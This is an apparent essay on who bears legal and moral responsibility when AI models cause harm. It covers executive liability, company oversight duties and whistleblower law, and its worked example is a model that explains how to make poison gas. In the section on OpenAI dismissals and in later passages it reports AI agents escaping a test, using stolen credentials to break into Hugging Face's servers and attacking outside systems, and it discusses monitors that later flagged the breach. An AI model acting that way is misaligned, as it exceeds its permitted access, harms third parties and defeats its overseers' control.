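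A first offence of this kind is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) notes that prosecutors rarely seek prison time. They sought it for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both men pleaded guilty and received three months in jail, although prosecutors had no evidence that either knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

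The doctrine applies only under certain statutes. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act include "any responsible corporate officer" among those prosecutors can charge. Prosecutors have also tried to use the doctrine under other environmental laws as a substitute for proof of knowledge, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon report that these attempts haven't entirely succeeded. Courts may let a jury infer from an officer's position that he knew about a violation, which is less drastic than convicting him without any proof of knowledge.

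No US statute applies the doctrine to AI models in general, so prosecutors couldn't use it against the chief executive in the poison gas example. They might be able to use it in a case about a medical chatbot, because the food and drug statute also covers medical devices, which can include software sold for diagnosing disease. If a developer marketed a chatbot for that purpose and it didn't meet the rules for devices, an executive with the power to correct the fault could be guilty even if he had never read the test results.

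### The Gree prosecution

Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran two California companies that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. US law required the companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately about any defect that could create a substantial hazard. The duty also applied to their directors, officers and agents as individuals.

In July 2012 Loh saw a video of a burning Gree dehumidifier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. Loh warned that the products should be recalled. He and Chu gave the CPSC's recall handbook to other officers and discussed the criminal liability they could face for withholding information. On 19 September they met representatives of the manufacturer, confirmed the defects, and agreed to "handle it cold"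 for six to nine months.

Over the next six months they learned of more fires, received a test report confirming the hazard, and heard from their own lawyer that they had to report it. They kept selling, and between January and April 2013 alone their companies sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers. When they finally reported to the CPSC in March and April, they left out the defects and described the products as "safe for use as intended". They stopped selling in June and later received more than $6 million in bonuses for their work on the dehumidifiers.

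The CPSC announced a recall of more than 2.2 million units that September. Recall notices eventually linked the products to more than 450 fires and $19 million in property damage, and prosecutors also cited four deaths. One couple bought a dehumidifier in December 2012, three months after the meeting with the manufacturer. In 2017 the dehumidifier set their house on fire, causing at least $528,300 in damage. An honest report in September 2012 might have kept that unit off the market, although the jury didn't have to decide this to convict.

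A grand jury indicted Loh and Chu in March 2019, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate executives are sentenced in first ever criminal prosecution* (2025). In November 2023 a jury convicted both of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report the defect, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison for Loh, but in June 2025 the judge gave him 40 months and a $12,000 fine, and gave Chu 38 months and a $5,000 fine. In *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California called theirs the first criminal case against executives for failing to report under the product safety law. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *Compliance lessons from 1st ever product safety sentences* (2025).

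Park's conviction depended on his position, whereas Loh and Chu could be convicted only if they had broken the law knowingly and wilfully. That is a much fairer basis for sending someone to prison, but it is harder to prove. In this case, the prosecution had unusually helpful evidence in Loh and Chu's emails about recalls and criminal liability.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

No equivalent offence applies to the executives of AI companies. SB 53, already in force, and the RAISE Act, effective January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both laws impose civil penalties on the developer but create no penalty for the executive who made the decision. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which in practice means a company.

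California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

In the poison gas example, suppose the chief executive also approved a public statement that the model's safeguards worked. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California could use it to fine the company, but not to fine or imprison him. An executive who deceived a federal agency would face more personal legal risk, because the conspiracy charge in the Gree case doesn't depend on what the company sells.

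### The oversight duty

Directors also owe duties to their own company. Delaware law governs most large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge held that directors must try to stay informed about whether their company is obeying the law, which includes setting up a reporting system and responding to its warnings. The judge also called a claim that directors had failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

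Holding directors personally liable for failing to do their job is difficult because the plaintiff has to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing it. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take it over if they give specific reasons to think that the board can't judge it impartially, usually because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

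In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. The company made little except ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying reports that apparently never reached the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board seemed to have made no real effort to monitor the most important risk in its business.

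The Delaware Court of Chancery soon applied the same reasoning to Boeing in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. According to the shareholders' allegations, which the court took as true at that stage of the case, no board committee was responsible for safety, and employees had no way to get safety complaints to the directors. The board held an optional call after the first crash, and in February 2019, weeks before the second, it decided to delay investigating the aircraft.

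The judge allowed the claim to go ahead on the grounds that the directors had failed to set up any system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored an obvious "red flag", the first crash. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families got none of it and had to pursue compensation separately. In 2020 Boeing had estimated that the crashes had cost it more than $22 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of its losses.

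Boeing had set up a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019, after the second crash. In the settlement it also promised that at least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee's work helped the directors when shareholders sued again, after a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers repairing rivets had removed the panel's four bolts and not put them back. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the board had received about manufacturing problems, which they argued were dozens of red flags.

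In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." To count as a red flag, a report must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, it must concern something similar to what later went wrong, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. The court found that reports about an inexperienced workforce described ordinary business risks, and that reports about debris in aircraft had nothing to do with missing bolts.

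A more troubling report concerned Boeing workers who sometimes certified manufacturing steps as complete when they weren't. In 2023 managers told the board that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The judge still found no red flag, because managers were working on the causes and had not told the directors that the board needed to act. This standard is generous, since two years without improvement is a good reason for a director to ask whether the plan is working.

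Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose law firm represented Boeing and its directors, recommend in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that boards keep records of their investigations and follow-up. The advice is sensible, but it also shows why the duty of oversight is a weak safeguard. A board that receives regular reports and asks a few questions is nearly immune from oversight liability, even if its decisions are poor.

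The poison gas memo is a better candidate for a red flag than anything in the second Boeing case. It described a particular fault in a particular model, nobody fixed the fault, and people died in the way the memo predicted. The directors' best defence would be that releasing the model was a business risk. Delaware judges leave such risks to the board, and few laws specify how safe an AI model must be.

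SB 53 weakens that defence, because it can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework promised not to release a model until its safeguards worked, the memo also warned the directors that the company was about to break the law. Delaware law doesn't allow directors to break the law knowingly for profit, so they couldn't argue that a $1 million fine was cheaper than a month's delay. SB 53 may therefore help shareholders to sue directors, even though it doesn't penalise directors itself.

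If the directors had instead questioned the chief executive, delayed the release for two weeks and accepted a new filter that turned out not to work, the claim would almost certainly fail. If it did succeed, the money would go to the developer, and the six victims' families would have to seek compensation another way.

### Should executives pay personally?

The main argument for personal liability is that a company's shareholders bear the cost of its fines, and most of them had no part in the decision. Suppose releasing a model on time would earn a company an extra $12 million but carry a 10% chance of a $200 million fine. The expected fine is $20 million, so the company would do better to wait. But a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares would bear only $80,000 of the expected $8 million loss. A $1 million bonus for meeting the deadline would more than offset that loss.

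Civil liability doesn't necessarily solve this, because companies and insurers often pay on an executive's behalf. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during the crashes, left with unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. Even in the Gree case, the two men's fines added up to less than 0.3% of their bonuses, though they also received prison sentences, which no company or insurer could serve for them.

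Making companies pay more would be a less drastic alternative. Peters & Peters' *ESG Enforcement Tracker* describes an importer that failed to report defective air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and a death. It had to pay about $16 million in civil penalties, or nearly $500 for each unit sold, and later received a criminal penalty. Shareholders who face fines on that scale have good reason to stop rewarding executives for taking such risks. The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are far too small to have this effect on a large developer. But companies can't pay more than they have, so even larger fines would fall short of the cost of very large harms.

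Opponents of personal liability worry that a company may scapegoat a middle manager when the public wants someone to blame after a disaster. The head of safety is an obvious target because her job title suggests the failure was hers, even if she had no power to delay the release. The *Park* test would protect her if she had no such power, but a chief executive could be convicted under it for a fault that several layers of managers had hidden from him. FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* calls for more protection for officers under food and drug law.

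A more serious objection for AI is that personal liability could make executives too cautious. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year and cause ten deaths. An executive who could go to prison for the deaths but gets little credit for the lives saved has a strong reason not to release it. Strict liability would make this worse, because no developer can prevent every harmful answer. A popular chatbot could give hundreds a day, and each would be a potential offence.

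An offence like the one in the Gree case would largely avoid this problem, because an executive can comply by telling the regulator what he knows. He doesn't have to withdraw a useful product or prevent every accident. Legislators could make it a crime to knowingly hide a serious danger from the authorities, and leave honest misjudgements to civil law.

British banking offers a model for other industries. Since 2016, British banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. At an AI company, such a record would have to name whoever could stop a release. If the chief executive overruled a head of safety who had recommended a month's delay, he would need a good reason, while she would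 have little to fear.

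## Whether researchers and employees must speak out

In the poison gas example, the head of safety warned the chief executive and the board, and the company released the model anyway. Before she tells anyone outside the company how easily an amateur could misuse the model, she needs to know whether she has a right to report the danger, whether the law would protect her from retaliation, and whether she has a duty to report.

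A researcher has a right to report a danger if disclosing it would break no law or binding promise. She has protection if her employer can't legally punish her for reporting it, and a duty if she would be at fault for keeping quiet. People often have one of these without the others. Most US employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, so a researcher may be free to talk to a newspaper and still lose her job for it. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require any of them to report.

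### Two theories of whistleblowing

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to people who can act on it. The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known theory of when employees should do this in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

De George thought an employee may go public if her company's product or policy will seriously harm people and she has told her immediate superior, then tried every other route inside the company, usually up to the board, without success. She *must* go public only if she also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that disclosure will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to herself.

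The head of safety has already told the board, so De George would consider it permissible for her to go public. Whether she is obliged to do so depends mostly on who could act on the news. Her test results are strong evidence, but if no agency can suspend the model and the chief executive is willing to endure the bad publicity, she might ruin her career and achieve very little.

Michael Davis criticized De George's theory in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for speaking and seldom prevent the harm, so De George's conditions imply that most of them had no duty to speak, yet many say they felt they had no choice. Many also report frauds or cover-ups that don't physically injure anyone.

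Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must disclose what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true. The duty holds even if she has no prospect of success.

For the researcher who trained the poison gas model, Davis's theory is more demanding than De George's. But suppose an employee on an unrelated product sees the test results by accident. She contributed nothing to the release, so Davis's theory wrongly implies that she has no duty to speak, even if one email from her would save lives. Barry and Øverland's ranking is better because it gives her some duty, though a less demanding one than the researcher's.

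Davis's theory also requires agreement that the company is doing wrong. Two researchers may accept the same estimate of a model's risks but disagree about whether releasing it is wrong, and then neither can use the theory to decide what to do.

### The Challenger engineers

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. After a cold launch in January 1985, he found that hot gas had leaked past some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. That July he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, in a memo that a seal failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

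On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing weather for the launch of the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

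Boisjoly had nearly met De George's conditions for going public. He couldn't have reached Thiokol's board in one night, but he had warned his superiors in writing and argued with the people making the decision. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know about the engineers' opposition, so a telephone call to one of them might have stopped the launch.

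It is less clear that he was obliged to make that call. His evidence had not convinced NASA's engineers, partly because gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. The flight records held stronger evidence. The commission found heat damage to the O-rings on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. Nobody presented that comparison on the conference call with NASA. De George counts evidence an employee could readily obtain, so Boisjoly may have met the evidence condition without realising it. But he had only about twelve hours, and little reason to expect a NASA official he didn't work with to side with him against his own company, so by De George's test he probably didn't have to do more.

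Davis's theory better explains what Boisjoly did afterwards, when he gave the commission his memos and described the call. Doing so could not save the crew, so it is hard to explain why he had to do it with a theory about preventing harm. On Davis's theory, he had to speak because his silence would have helped his company hide what it had done.

Thiokol moved Boisjoly off his normal work after he testified. It did the same to Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, who had refused to sign the launch recommendation. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left and later sued Thiokol without success.

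### Professions that have to report

No statute told Boisjoly to ring NASA's leaders that night. Some other professions have much more exact duties.

Companies that supply safety parts to US nuclear plants must follow a rule called 10 CFR Part 21. When a supplier finds that a part departs from its specification, it normally has 60 days to work out whether this could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company must have procedures for passing a junior engineer's finding to that person, so she doesn't have to contact the NRC herself.

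Auditors come from outside the company but depend on it for their fees. Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and management doesn't fix it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if they resign.

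Lawyers have a weaker duty because they owe their clients confidentiality. SEC rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require them to report evidence of a serious violation as far up as the board if necessary. They may then tell the SEC in some circumstances, but they don't have to. The SEC proposed requiring some outside lawyers to resign and tell it they had, but never adopted the proposal.

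The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" when their judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life.

| Profession | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers | Directors and responsible officers | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | The NRC | Within two days of learning of the defect, and in writing within 30 | Civil penalty for knowingly failing to report |
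| Auditors | The audit firm | Likely illegal acts | Management and the audit committee, then the board, then the SEC | One business day for each of the last two steps | Civil penalty for wilful breach |
| Lawyers | Lawyers who act for companies before the SEC | Evidence of a material violation | The chief legal officer, then the board or one of its committees | At once, then higher if there is no proper response in a reasonable time | The SEC can suspend or bar them |
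| Engineers | Members of the society | Overruled judgments that endanger life or property | The employer or client and any appropriate authority | No fixed deadline | Loss of membership, or of a licence if state rules match |

The engineers' code would be the hardest of these to enforce in AI research, because researchers have no licence to lose. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, already tells its members they have an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". But it can only expel members who ignore this, and many AI researchers aren't members.

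The nuclear rule would transfer most easily, since it depends on a person's position in a company and doesn't require them to hold a licence. It also applies before an accident, whereas SB 53's rule on reporting critical safety incidents mostly covers events that have already happened. A defect would be harder to define in a language model than in a nuclear valve, which has a specification, because every model gives some dangerous answers. Legislators could start with the safeguards that a developer's published framework relies on. If tests show that one of these doesn't work, a named officer would have two days to tell the regulator.

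The lawyers' rule would suit individual researchers better. They would have to report serious dangers to their superiors and could go outside the organization if nobody responded, but they wouldn't face punishment for misjudging when to do so. The auditors' rule would suit independent evaluators that test models for developers, such as the nonprofit METR. An evaluator that found a grave danger couldn't fulfill its duty by quietly ending the contract.

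### The Right to Warn letter and the law

AI employees have mostly asked for the right to speak out and protection when they do, rather than a duty to speak out. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024).

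That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to promise not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories sought these voluntary promises because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

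The letter had a mixed reception. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn of problems that haven't happened yet, but said that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That remark would be much harder to make now, after the chatbot deaths and Tumbler Ridge, but it shows how hard it is to meet De George's evidence condition when a danger is new.

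California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report. But the protection applies only to staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those staff could still report a breach of SB 53 itself, however few people were at risk. The law doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or an outside safety group, and its provision on catastrophic risk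 probably wouldn't cover OpenAI staff who wanted the company to tell the police about one user planning a shooting.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, goes further. It would protect workers, including contractors, who report to regulators, Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. Employees couldn't sign these rights away. Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the bills before it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

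In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report to their employer or to the authorities. It also protects those who go public if the authorities don't act within a set period, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. The directive would do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

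### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

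OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It didn't connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face.

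OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The same outlet reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company had reason to worry about secrets.

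Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press that OpenAI was working on models that would be harder to monitor, and say such a leak would have damaged their own work on limits that several companies could accept. They also say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

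Korbak and Wang say they were given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

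On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November.

Outsiders would need to see the messages, and the policies in force when they were sent, to judge whether the firings were justified. The use of disappearing messages could indicate leaking or just the ordinary caution of people who work on security. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its model designs, even if that person works on safety. But OpenAI could have told its staff which rules the three had broken without revealing any secrets. Because it didn't, a colleague who needs to speak to an outside evaluator has to guess what is safe, which discourages reporting even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to write down how employees may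 work with outside groups. Written rules would be useful whichever account of the firings is true.

The three don't fit either theory of whistleblowing very well. By their own account they were doing their jobs, and they went public only after losing them. SB 53 might not have protected their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is an authority the law lists.

### What happens to whistleblowers

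Alexander Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Those are the most dramatic cases, so they exaggerate the risk of an ordinary report. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, found that 79% of US workers who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had faced retaliation, but it also counted milder treatment, such as being ignored by a manager. These figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts of their treatment.

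Laws against retaliation have often been a weak remedy. Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for corporate whistleblowers, employees won only 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided. Some of the losing claims presumably deserved to fail, and the figure excludes settlements, but few employees would risk their careers for such a small chance of winning.

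The motive for a dismissal is especially hard to prove. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 after she had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a court might struggle too. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring an employee to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

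People also overestimate their courage. In a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues, a researcher asked students in Amsterdam to help recruit others for a plainly unethical study. They could refuse, or report it to an ethics committee. About 77% of the 149 students complied and only 9% reported it. Among other students who only heard the situation described, about 65% predicted that they would report it. An employee who joins an AI company expecting to speak up if things go wrong should therefore doubt that prediction, and decide in advance what she would report and to whom.

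### How far an employee has to go

An objection inside the company is usually enough if it reaches someone who can fix the problem and that person gives a reasonable answer. It should be in writing, so that nobody can later say they didn't understand. Colleagues who share the concern should sign the objection together, since a company can dismiss one critic much more easily than the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*.

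An employee who raises a concern and gets an unreasonable answer still has a duty to speak out. The House Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, describes two OpenAI employees who told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly didn't dispute the danger, but replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. By warning them, the two employees had done what their duty first required, and after that answer they would have been justified in going to the board or a regulator.

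Acting on their warning might have helped. Constantin reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI ran this test after it knew what had gone wrong, so monitors installed earlier could have done worse.

An employee who resigns stops contributing to the danger, but the work she has already done stays in the product. If she leaves quietly, she warns nobody, and the company may lose its best critic. Someone who resigns over a serious danger should at least tell the board why. Staying can be justified if she still has influence, though the argument that someone worse would replace her is open to the same objections as a company's claim that its rivals would build the technology anyway.

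A public resignation can do more. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, left in 2024 partly to speak with fewer constraints. He thought people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral, and Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. People with knowledge of negotiations over a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate said the resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). AI agents were breaking into outside systems at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the resignation changed, but it was still far more than most employees would have expected based on De George's fifth condition.

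Going to the press should be a duty only in extreme cases, where the evidence is strong, many lives are at risk and nobody with authority will act. It is permissible much more often, because the whistleblower herself bears some of the consequences of a mistake.

Senior employees have a greater duty to act. An engineer can normally rely on her manager to pass on a warning, unless she has reason to think he won't. The head of safety can't leave it to someone else, because passing on warnings is her job. Once the board has ignored her memo about poison gas, she should report the danger to the authorities, who can at least start asking questions. The chief executive doesn't need to blow the whistle, because he can stop the model's release himself.

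Confidentiality agreements deserve some respect because leaks of valuable model designs could help thieves or reckless competitors. But nobody can reasonably promise to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens. A promise never to criticise an employer has even less moral weight, because it forbids true statements that reveal no secrets. A 2016 US federal law protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an employee who reports one should describe the test the model failed without explaining how the model works, and see a lawyer first if there is time.

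Publishing *hazardous information* can be wrong even when there is a duty to report it. If the head of safety published the exact requests that make the model explain how to produce poison gas, anyone who wanted to make the gas could use them. She should give the requests only to people who can fix or verify the fault, and tell the public only that the safeguard fails.

An employee who is unsure whether a detail is safe to publish should also ask someone she trusts before publishing it. Suppose 20 employees know a dangerous detail that nobody should publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public needs it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though 19 of the 20 would probably have advised against it. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

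## Regulators and governments that were warned

Suppose the head of safety takes her memo about poison gas to a federal agency that has the power to suspend the model. An official reads the memo, agrees with it and does nothing. The victims' families can sue the developer, but they will probably get nothing from the agency, even though its official knew as much as the chief executive did.

### The discretionary function exception

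Traditionally, nobody could sue a government without its consent. The US Congress gave that consent for many cases in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. A later statute stops them from suing the employees personally.

The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover claims over an official's performance of a "discretionary function", or failure to perform it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", as quoted by UpCounsel. Congress wanted to keep judges from using damages suits to second-guess social, economic and political decisions, according to LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*.

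Courts apply the exception using a two-step test from the US Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral polio vaccine he took at two months old, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that the manufacturer had to submit, and had later approved a batch that didn't meet the standards.

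A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy told him exactly what to do, he didn't, and the exception doesn't apply. The family could sue over the missing data because the rules didn't allow a licence without it. The claim about the batch was less clear-cut because no regulation required officials to test every batch. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed. If so, officials had no choice but to block a batch that failed. The Court let both claims proceed.

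If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it was a policy choice. Four years before *Berkovitz*, the Supreme Court had rejected claims over a fatal fire on a Varig airliner that federal inspectors had certified. LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* explains that the aviation agency could decide how best to inspect aircraft with its resources, but nobody had the discretion to approve a bad batch of vaccine.

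The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step much easier for the government. Federal regulators had persuaded Thomas Gaubert to give up control of a Texas savings bank, then helped choose its new managers and advised on its daily business. The bank became insolvent, and Gaubert sued for $100 million. He argued that day-to-day management isn't policy, but the Court held that it can be. The test is whether a decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", even if the official never thought about policy. The Court gave careless driving by an official on government business as an example of conduct the exception wouldn't protect.

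If the law says his agency "may" suspend a dangerous model, then the official with the poison gas memo is legally protected, even though he believed the memo. The law gave him a choice, and a lawyer can easily connect that choice to policy concerns such as a staff shortage or the benefits of innovation.

Some lower courts won't protect the government from lawsuits over laziness. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), an appeals court let a prisoner sue over a broken exercise machine because the inspector might not have bothered to look at the cable. But a regulator who ignored a warning can usually say that he considered it and had other priorities.

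Claimants do better when they can point to a mandatory rule that the government didn't follow. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the state's suit over pipeline protests on federal land. North Dakota argued that the Army Corps of Engineers had let protesters stay without following its own mandatory permit procedure. In 2025 a federal judge awarded the state almost $28 million.

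### No general right to protection

The families could argue instead that the Constitution obliged the government to protect the victims. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Randy DeShaney was beating his young son, Joshua. A caseworker visited the home, recorded the injuries she saw, and left Joshua there. In 1984 his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage, and the caseworker said afterwards that she "just knew the phone would ring some day."

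The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution limits what a state may do to people but doesn't generally require it to protect them from one another. The state would have had a duty to protect Joshua if it had been holding him in custody. Many lower courts also recognise such a duty when officials create or increase the danger. An agency that merely left a dangerous model on sale would probably fit neither exception.

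### The European duty to protect life

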